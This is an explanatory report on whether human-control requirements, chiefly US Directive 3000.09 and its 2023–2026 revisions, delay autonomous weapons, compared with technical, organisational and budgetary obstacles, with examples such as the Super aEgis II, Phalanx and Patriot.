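# Do Human-Control Requirements Slow the Deployment of Autonomous Weapons?

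## What human control means, and how to tell what delays a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used some of these weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and several militaries are now adding drones whose software can find and attack targets on the ground. Governments, campaigners, technology companies and many military officers want people to keep control over such weapons. Their demands, or human-control requirements, range from national policies and contract terms to a proposed treaty that states have discussed in Geneva for more than a decade. Some require a person to approve every attack, while others are much less strict.

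People who follow the field disagree about whether autonomous weapons would have entered service sooner without human-control requirements. Some think the requirements hold back weapons that are ready for use. Others think the weapons are late because they do not work well enough, and would be late under any rules.

### Autonomy and the human role

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars use much the same wording. Government experts in Geneva agreed on a similar text in 2026, limited to lethal weapons. Lundgren and Wood argue that the standard view is too broad. It includes weapons without artificial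 intelligence, such as missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar and even landmines.

Narrower definitions also have problems. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, and could then state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The definition also affects what can count as delayed. Under the broad definition, autonomous weapons arrived long ago, so only particular kinds, in particular uses, can be late.

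A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, rank them, choose when to fire and steer the weapon on its last stretch of flight. A target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks; "any tank of this model" is too broad. The line is still blurred, as an example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) shows. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether a person has still selected the targets.

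A single weapon can fall on either side of the line. The Super aEgis II is a gun turret for guarding borders and bases, which the South Korean company DODAAM finished developing in 2010. It picks out people by their heat and movement, at up to 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night, and it can speak a warning to them. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe its three modes:

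- With a human in the loop, the gun cannot attack until a person approves that attack. The operator enters a password to unlock the firing mechanism and then gives the command to shoot.
- With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- With the human out of the loop, the gun fires by itself and nobody supervises it in real time.

The gun is semi-autonomous with a human in the loop. It is autonomous in the other two modes, because a supervisor with a stop button does not select the targets. American planners use the same vocabulary. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes current practice as human in the loop. The doctrine also refers to possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to a human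 on the loop.

### Meaningful human control

The call for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a campaign group in London. In a background paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016) derived it from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the cue, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Having a human in the loop may therefore not be enough. An operator of the Super aEgis II who approves every alert without reading it is in the loop but does not meet the standard. Article 36 asked for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgement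 with a chance to intervene; and people who are accountable for the outcome.

The standard can also require less than a human in the loop. It applies to each attack, and one attack may involve several targets. A commander who knows what the gun will fire at, and has confined it to a small area for a short time, may be in control of shots that nobody approves individually. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for SIPRI and the Red Cross, develops this idea. It lists limits on the weapon's targets, running time and area, limits on its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out, and supervision by an operator. All of these count as human control, but only supervision requires a person at a screen.

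Many states adopted the phrase but meant different things by it. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left open whether they meant control over a weapon, some of its functions or each attack. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Geneva experts have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the human role vary with the weapon and its use.

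### The law that applies to any attack

Every attack, whatever the human role in it, must meet three rules of the law of war set out in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who have surrendered or can no longer fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule of precaution, those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, choose their means carefully, and cancel or suspend the attack if circumstances require it.

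Article 36 of the same treaty, after which the campaign group is named, requires states to check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it in war. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen could identify such a review procedure in fewer than 20 of the 174 states that had joined the treaty. The United States has not joined the treaty but also reviews its weapons.

None of this amounts to an explicit demand for a human in the loop, and lawyers disagree about how much human judgement the rules imply. The Super aEgis II cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. Some lawyers conclude that letting such a gun fire by itself would always be unlawful. Others answer that it depends on the place: in a strip of land where nobody expects civilians, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, the gun would have no such distinction to draw. (It has never stood there, since the armistice of 1953 bars weapons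 from the zone.)

Proportionality is harder, because military advantage has no objective measure. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher think a person could do the weighing in advance, by programming a cautious ceiling on civilian harm and then restricting where and when the weapon operates. Article 36 rejects this. It reads the law as requiring people to judge each attack in the circumstances of the moment, and holds that programming that judgement into a machine abandons it. The disagreement affects delay because better software and tighter limits can make more uses lawful if Schmitt and Thurnher are right, whereas no improvement in the software can replace the person if Article 36 is right.

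### Two explanations of delay

Hepworth and colleagues, who work in Australia, argue that requiring meaningful human control makes it harder for armed forces to gain the military advantages of AI, because it presupposes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a commander states the intent and the limits, much as for a trusted subordinate, and leaves more of the execution to the machine. Their argument is conceptual and illustrated with an imagined operation, so it gives a reason to expect delay but does not measure it.

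Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, attributed delay to the armed forces themselves. In a 2014 report that Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, he compared the resistance to uninhabited combat systems with the navy's old resistance to steam and the army's attachment to horses. He wrote that the Pentagon was therefore failing to invest in technology that could transform war. Boulanin and Verbruggen also cite a survey of US Air Force pilots, published in 2007, in which a third of the participants would rather have left the service than fly a drone. The reluctance was real, but it concerned aircraft that a person flies from the ground, which are not autonomous weapons.

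The British Ministry of Defence gave the technical explanation in a 2011 doctrine note, which Article 36 quoted at length to criticise it. The ministry's planners thought an unmanned aircraft could attack based on its own sensor data and be "entirely legal", provided its control system properly applied the law of war. They saw engineering as the obstacle, because such operations would be "a considerable technological challenge" and the software would be slow and extremely expensive to test and certify. They expected the necessary artificial intelligence in less than 15 years, a period that ended in 2026. Article 36 objected that the planners had treated a moral judgement as a software problem.

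In the British note, planners judged a degree of autonomous operation "probably achievable now" where targets stand out against an empty background, but not in crowded cities and coasts. The same technology can be ready for use at sea years before it is ready for use in a town. So neither explanation can be true of autonomous weapons in general, and each has to be checked for a given weapon in a given use.

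### A test for the obstacle that sets the date

Rules and technology are not the only candidates. Boulanin and Verbruggen spent a year on their survey, reading the literature and interviewing experts, and found five sorts of obstacle: technological, institutional, legal, normative and economic. A list of this kind shows what might hold a weapon up. To find out what does, it helps to give each obstacle the date on which it clears. A weapon can enter service only when all of them have cleared, so the date of deployment T is the latest of the separate dates:

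T = max(T_technology, T_rules, T_money and production, T_organisation)

T_technology is the date when the weapon works reliably enough for its intended use. T_rules is the date when law, policy and political approval permit that use. T_money and production is the date when a government has paid for the weapon and factories can supply it. T_organisation is the date when a force has the trained people, procedures and will to use it. SIPRI's five obstacles fit into these four terms as follows.

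| Obstacle | What Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Systems coped badly with complex and hostile surroundings, and engineers lacked ways to test systems that learn | T_technology |
| Institutional | Many soldiers distrusted the systems, and some saw a threat to their profession | T_organisation |
| Legal | International law restricts autonomous targeting and, in most circumstances, requires some human control or oversight | T_rules |
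| Normative | Pressure from civil society made such weapons politically sensitive | T_rules |
| Economic | Budgets were limited, and procurement systems suited autonomy poorly | T_money and production |

The survey is now dated. For example, it reported that the performance of target-recognition software deteriorated quickly in clutter and bad weather, which is poor evidence about the software of 2026. It also predicted that armed forces would adopt autonomy slowly and in small steps unless a major war broke out between modern militaries, so it did not present the dates as fixed.

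The obstacle with the latest date is the binding constraint, and only removing that one brings deployment forward. Suppose a country is developing a loitering munition (an armed drone that circles an area, then dives on a target and is destroyed with it) and wants it to hunt armoured vehicles without an operator. The software will be reliable enough in 2031. A policy against such use runs until 2028. Money and production will be in place by 2029, and trained units by 2030.

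| Situation | Technology | Rules | Money and production | Organisation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2031 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Government lifts the policy in 2026 | 2031 | 2026 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Engineers finish three years early | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Policy runs until 2034 instead | 2031 | 2034 | 2029 | 2030 | 2034 |

Lifting the policy two years early changes nothing, because the software is still not ready until 2031. Speeding up the engineering by three years brings deployment forward by only one year, because the units then become the constraint. In the last row, the policy does delay deployment, and abolishing it would move the date from 2034 to 2031. The delay a rule causes is therefore the gap between its own date and the latest of the other dates, or zero if its own date is earlier. If the last two obstacles clear in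 the same year, removing only one of them does not bring deployment forward.

No document records these dates, and the people best placed to know them often have an interest in the answer. A manufacturer may prefer to blame a policy rather than its own software, and a ministry may call a weapon immature to avoid a political argument. Events provide better evidence. A finished weapon may have sat in storage waiting for approval, or a government may have waived a rule, which shows whether deployment followed. A rival force without the rule may also have fielded the same kind of weapon earlier.

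### When one date moves another

The four dates often depend on one another, although the formula treats them as independent. For example, a rule can push back the technology date. The Department of Defense requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons pass realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and that they be suitably retested after changes. This testing can take a very long time. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that the more situations a system can respond to, the more combinations its testers face, until nobody can check them all. A system that goes on learning in the field would need a new test each time it learned something, and in 2017 engineers had no reliable way to do this.

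If two of the years before 2031 in the loitering munition example go on tests that only the policy requires, abolishing the policy now moves the technology date to 2029 and deployment to 2030, when the units are ready. The policy therefore delays deployment by a year, although it seemed to cause no delay. But the weapon that arrives in 2030 is also less thoroughly tested. Whether a weapon is ready always depends on somebody's standard of acceptable failure, so part of T_technology is a policy choice.

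Rules can also speed deployment. With a clear requirement, engineers know what to build and avoid a redesign later. Tests give soldiers grounds for trust, which is why advocates of autonomy put such weight on them, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. That trust brings T_organisation forward. Investment is the hardest influence to trace. If Scharre was right that resistance in 2014 kept money away from the technology, a weapon's apparent technical immaturity today may be the result of an attitude that has since disappeared.

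Poor reliability can also be the reason for the rule. According to Just Security, restrictions that keep an operator in charge of weapons able to act alone often derive from remaining technical limits, such as hacking, unforeseen reactions to the surroundings and attacks on the wrong target. Suppose the policy on the loitering munition has no fixed end, and the government will approve the weapon one year after the software proves reliable. The software is ready in 2031, so approval comes in 2032 and determines the deployment date. Scrapping the approval step would gain one year. Making the software reliable by 2028 would bring approval forward to 2029 and deployment to 2030, a gain of two years. The technology therefore accounts for more of the delay, even though the rule is strictly the binding constraint.

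This does not hold for every rule. Article 36 states that its legal argument does not depend on what future machines will be able to do. If a government adopts a requirement on that ground, only a political decision can remove it, however good the software becomes. The reasons officials give for a requirement are therefore evidence of whether engineering progress would have removed the obstacle anyway.

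### Delay, redesign and restricted use

A human-control requirement can affect a weapon without delaying it. People tend to use "holding back" for three different outcomes: the weapon enters service later, its makers change the design, or a force fields it without using all of its autonomy.

In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, set out to reduce delay in the plain sense for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told officials to finish legal reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, to stop repeating safety reviews that another part of the department had already done, and to speed up access to radio frequencies and networks. He evidently believed that approvals were causing delay, but none of these barriers is a requirement for human control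 over attacks. T_rules covers many kinds of permission, so a slow approval process does not prove that the human-control part of it is slow.

DODAAM originally built the Super aEgis II to carry out the whole process by itself, from detection to firing. Prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added the in-the-loop and on-the-loop modes. This requirement for human control came from customers who doubted the technology, not from a treaty or law.

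The same gun is also an example of restricted use. According to DODAAM, every user in 2017 had set it to the in-the-loop mode, although it could fire without approval. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can also carry out an entire mission on its own, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator still decides whether it attacks.

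"Deployment" of weapons like these can mean either entering service or being allowed to attack without human approval. The Super aEgis II had entered service by 2017, when it was reportedly guarding air bases in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but it was not yet allowed to attack by itself. The Bullfrog, a newer robotic machine-gun mount, also keeps a human in control of firing. The US Marine Corps has chosen it for a $6.2 million prototype contract, TechSpot reported in 2026. Its software detects, identifies and tracks targets, but an operator must approve each decision to fire. This approval step determines how marines will use the gun, but it need not delay its delivery.

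## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no other country had yet published so detailed a policy on the subject. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It is an internal order, not a law, so agencies outside the department, such as the CIA, do not have to follow it. The directive does not require a person to take part in every decision to attack, although senior American officers have said that Pentagon policy does.

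### Human judgment and testing

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Its main rule requires designers to build the weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense did not define "appropriate" in either version.

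Horowitz (2025) directed the office that rewrote the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he interprets the Pentagon's requirement for human judgment as calling for an informed human decision before the use of force. One of his examples is a future air-to-air missile that uses image-recognition software to find its target in an area without communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator decides to launch the missile, after which nobody can overrule it. Horowitz considers these two decisions sufficient human judgment, and points out that pilots already fire radar-guided missiles on the same terms.

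He expects humans to play a larger role in more confusing surroundings. He can imagine an uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers on a commander's orders, once tests have shown that it identifies them accurately. An autonomous tank would probably need extensive human oversight because it could meet so many situations and targets. The human role that the directive requires can therefore shrink as the software improves.

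A weapon must also finish its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre (2023) concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and he annotated the new one clause by clause.

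The testing rules cover every weapon under the directive, whichever purchasing route the armed forces use. Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, check that the weapon can withstand cyberattacks, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its AI software on new data. If a later change gives the software a new operating state, that state needs its own tests, and some changes may require testing the whole weapon again. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, but the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

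Most of this testing does not come from a demand for human control. Horowitz writes that the Pentagon already had equally rigorous requirements for weapons in general. If he is right, abolishing the directive would leave most of the testing in place.

### The senior review

Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

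Formal development begins only after a project has matured its technology and reduced the main risks. Until then, the armed forces can do research, build prototypes and run experiments without a senior review. Fielding means making a weapon available for real operations rather than tests and exercises. The officials must verify seven points at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
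|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it in the planned use | Demonstrations show that the weapon, procedures and training allow it |
| Limits on the attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or asks an operator | – |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | – |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | The safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
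| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Training | – | Operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do |
| Controls | – | Operators can read the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use follows them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

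The 2012 version had eleven points. The revision added the risk to non-targets and, at both stages, the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The directive sets no deadline for the officials' decision.

The directive's first version left it unclear whether software had to be reviewed again after each update, which was a problem for programs that learn from data because they need regular retraining. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that repeated reviews could turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. The 2023 version requires a new review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so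 much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

Officials had also not known how to apply for a review. The revision names an office that receives requests and sets up a working group to advise whether a weapon needs a review. Purchasing officials must now record why an exempt weapon is exempt. Scharre describes this as adding a box to tick, so that someone always asks whether a weapon needs a review.

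### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks that are very sudden or very numerous. An operator must supervise them, and they may fire only at objects, not at people.
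- Autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again under supervision and only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal and non-physical means against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The Super aEgis II, the South Korean gun turret with three modes, would need the review if an American force wanted to buy it as it stands, because it has autonomous modes and targets people. The force could avoid the review by ordering a version that fires only with an operator's approval. The rule therefore gives a manufacturer or buyer in a hurry a reason to leave out the autonomous modes.

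The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) quotes Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, who thought it made autonomous weapons much easier to use. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies. If it had an autonomous cannon to defend itself, it could fight any enemy tanks it came across without senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside. Scharre also noticed that the new exemption, unlike the one for bases and crewed vehicles, is not limited to local defence against sudden or massed attacks.

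For any other autonomous weapon, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both stages of the review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version of the directive joined the three officials who could request a waiver with "and". The new version uses "or", which Scharre reads as letting any one of the reviewers request a waiver without the others' agreement. The old waiver provision explicitly kept the legal review in force. The new one does not mention it, but a separate paragraph of the directive still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

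### No ban and no human in the loop

The 2023 version includes a flowchart for officials proposing a weapon. They check whether an earlier approval or an exemption covers it and, if neither does, send it to senior review. The chart ends with the weapon either going ahead or not being developed or fielded, so reviewers can refuse a particular weapon. But the directive does not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon in advance, even those that target people.

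The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. Requiring a person to approve every attack would also make little sense alongside the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons. These weapons attack without further action by an operator, so under such a rule senior officials would have none to review.

A clause in the 2012 version came closer to such a rule. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if the vehicle lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version omits the clause, but this probably changes little. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it would still need the senior review unless another exemption applied.

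Nuclear weapons are the exception. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the US government committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Horowitz considers the wording awkward but defensible, because these weapons are uniquely destructive and the government needs to make clear that such decisions belong at the highest level. Neither reason depends on how well the software works, so better software would not remove this requirement, although it might remove one set under the "appropriate levels" standard.

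### The belief in a rule that does not exist

Allen collected examples of officers who misunderstood the policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled capabilities and requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that his office lacked the authority to take a human out of the loop. Under existing policy, he said, "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that any lethal attack on a person required a human decision, which he believed was well within current policy. The news outlet that reported his remarks, Breaking Defense, also called this requirement official policy.

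Pelini, an officer who set requirements for autonomous defences against drones, believed they were prohibited. Allen found this mistake remarkable because the 2012 directive allowed such defences and exempted them from the senior review when they protected crewed bases and vehicles.

Horowitz thinks such beliefs create "imaginary — and then real — barriers", because people avoid autonomy out of fear of bureaucratic constraints, whatever the state of the technology. He also blames senior leaders for talking about a human in the loop as if it were policy. A commander always authorises the use of force, so a human is always in the loop in some sense, but does not necessarily approve each target. Horowitz would drop the phrase and speak of human responsibility for the use of force.

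The examples of Pelini and Murray show that the belief reached people with influence over new weapons, but not that it stopped any particular weapon. Horowitz names no project that its sponsors abandoned or postponed because of it, and since he helped revise the directive, he has some interest in blaming its readers. But his complaint does not depend on the two officers alone. He wrote more than two years after the revision, which was partly meant to clear up the confusion, and found the same myths still circulating.

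### Readings of the 2023 revision

The revised directive had 24 pages, up from 15, and more conditions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association nevertheless told Breaking Defense that its purpose was "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know what they had to do. Scharre agreed that the old text had set up a review without explaining how to carry it out. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to a rule that directives must be renewed every ten years.

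Human Rights Watch also thought the more detailed procedures might speed up the development of autonomous weapons, and objected for that reason. The organisation wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. It criticised the directive for leaving open what an "appropriate level" of judgment is and who decides. It called the waiver a significant loophole and noted that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control". A Pentagon official explained at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

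Human Rights Watch welcomed the new limit on the area of an attack, but its main criticism is that the directive does too little to restrain these weapons. Allen called the review "incredibly rigorous". He said each requirement called for considerable evidence, and he doubted that anyone would easily get the signatures of the highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries. (The 2012 version required the signature of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs himself.) But Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should be able to meet.

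A vague standard can slow a weapon's deployment or let it proceed. Officials who want the weapon can decide that a commander's order to launch is enough human judgment, while cautious officials can ask for an operator at a screen. Only the reviewers' decisions would show how they apply the standard, and the Pentagon has disclosed very little about those decisions.

### What is public about the reviews

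In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Allen wrote in 2022 that no organisation in the department had tried to take a weapon through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons and said only that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which ones the directive covered. No later count appears to be public. It is also unknown how long a review takes, or whether the reviewing officials have ever refused a weapon or granted a waiver.

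There are several possible reasons why no weapon was reviewed up to 2019. Perhaps no autonomous weapon outside the exemptions was far enough along to need approval, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for those that were. In either case, the review requirement would not have delayed any weapons. But sponsors may also have dropped or redesigned their weapons because the process seemed too daunting, and those who believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited would never have applied.

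Breaking Defense reported that even the most advanced programmes were still experimental in early 2023, which gives some support to the view that the weapons were not far enough along. These programmes included the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (drones that fly alongside crewed fighters) and the Navy's uncrewed ships. None had reached the stage of the first review. This does not rule out deterrence, because a list of programmes does not include projects that sponsors never started.

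### The rule in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on targeting, the process by which American forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, which became known in June through a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The doctrine says that the speed of future warfare and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and that commanders need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it supplies none. The doctrine describes how forces may fight in future and does not change the approvals that a weapon needs.

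A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may fairly describe how the department uses AI, but the directive does not require it. Such statements make it easy for officers to keep believing that it does.

On 5 June the president ordered a revision of the directive. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also sets terms for companies that supply AI. In it, the White House accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". The memorandum gives the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the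 rules for the Autonomous Warfare Command may still change. The Pentagon wants the command in initial operation by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The memorandum calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers" to AI without listing them, and it does not direct the Pentagon to abolish the senior review or the standard of human judgment. It also calls for reliable, controllable systems, and defines a controllable system as one whose operation people can monitor and correct as needed. Taken literally, this might be more than the 2023 directive requires, because nobody can correct Horowitz's imagined missile after launch. A new directive could therefore shorten the approval process and still require more human supervision.

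Congress may also put the rules into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which includes a section on autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee largely endorses these weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft would also make the senior review and the duty to ensure appropriate human judgment legal requirements. As of the July report, both houses of Congress still had to pass the bill and the president still had to sign it.

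The draft specifies what human judgment involves in more detail than the directive does. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would also have to record how it selected its targets. These provisions come close to requiring a human on the loop, though not in the loop. If Congress applied them strictly, they could rule out weapons meant to operate where jamming has cut the link to the operator, and operating without that link is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. The effect would depend largely on whether limits set before launch counted as supervision.

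The draft's nuclear provision is narrower than the 2022 policy. It would prohibit using autonomy or AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but does not cover all the actions that inform the president's decision. It also leaves out the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

Testing could become a new source of delay. Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. In the same year, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. If the tests remain compulsory and fewer people are available to run them, weapons may have to wait for testing, as much because of the shortage of money as because of the rule.

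### Whether the directive sets the date

The directive delays a weapon's deployment only if everything else is ready and the weapon is still waiting for approval. No such weapon is publicly known. The waiver makes a long wait less likely in wartime, because one reviewer can request it and one official can grant it. The waiver is less useful for a weapon intended for a possible war in the Pacific, because the military need may be real but hard to present as urgent.

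The false belief that autonomous weapons are prohibited could cause more delay than the review. Suppose an office could have started work in 2024 on a missile that hunts for ships by itself. Development takes four years and the two reviews add one more, so the missile enters service in 2029. If the officer in charge thinks such missiles are prohibited and learns otherwise only in 2027, it enters service in 2032. A call to the working group in 2024 would have prevented that three-year delay, whereas abolishing the reviews would save one year at most. These figures are invented, and the year for the reviews is a guess because no real figure is public.

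This delay belongs to T_organisation, not T_rules, because the rule already permits the missile. A new directive would remove the delay only if weapons planners read it or their superiors explained it to them. According to Horowitz, the 2023 clarification did not achieve this, so he recommends better communication rather than looser rules.

Hegseth's memorandum of September 2026 provides some evidence about what was delaying counter-drone weapons, for which Pelini had thought human approval compulsory in 2021. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth told officials to explain every refusal in writing, and told applicants to notify his office if an approval authority had not answered within 30 days. Neither the senior review nor a human in the loop was among the delays he set out to remove, so by 2026 he evidently thought the main delays had other causes. The memorandum cannot show whether the belief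 that human approval was compulsory had delayed these weapons earlier.

There is less evidence about weapons that hunt targets without an operator and fall outside the exemptions. Up to 2023 the leading programmes had not reached the first review, which suggests that technology and development time were the constraint. The record does not cover what happened after that. The revision that the White House has ordered may provide better evidence. If the Pentagon abolishes the senior review and finished weapons enter service within a few months, the review was probably delaying them, but if none appear for years, the delay had another cause.

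## Ship and missile defences that fire by themselves

When the Pentagon exempted supervised defences of bases and crewed ships from its senior review, such weapons were already decades old. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defences, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

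### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, which navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is within a range the crew can adjust. If all three conditions hold, the gun can fire without a further order. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) points out that such guns cannot go looking for targets and that operators are always present to take over.

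Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, connects a long-range radar to the ship's displays and missiles. It can also engage targets by itself, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that full automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, entered service in 1984. Its semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop. In automatic mode, with the human on the loop, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought Safeguard a poor model for a weapon that operates in lower and much busier airspace.

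### The time budget

Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and a ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. The crew has 20,000 / 300, or about 67 seconds, before it hits. If an operator needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot, the number of missiles the ship can handle is:

n = distance / (speed × time per approval) = 20,000 / (300 × 10) = 6.7, rounded down to 6

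If seven missiles arrive together, the operator runs out of time before dealing with the last one, however many interceptors the ship carries. These invented examples show that the result depends heavily on the threat.

| Threat | Speed | Detected at | Time available | Approvals at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 300 m/s | 20 km | 67 seconds | 6 |
| The same missile, detected late | 300 m/s | 10 km | 33 seconds | 3 |
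| Supersonic missile | 900 m/s | 20 km | 22 seconds | 2 |
| Slow drone | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 seconds | 10 |

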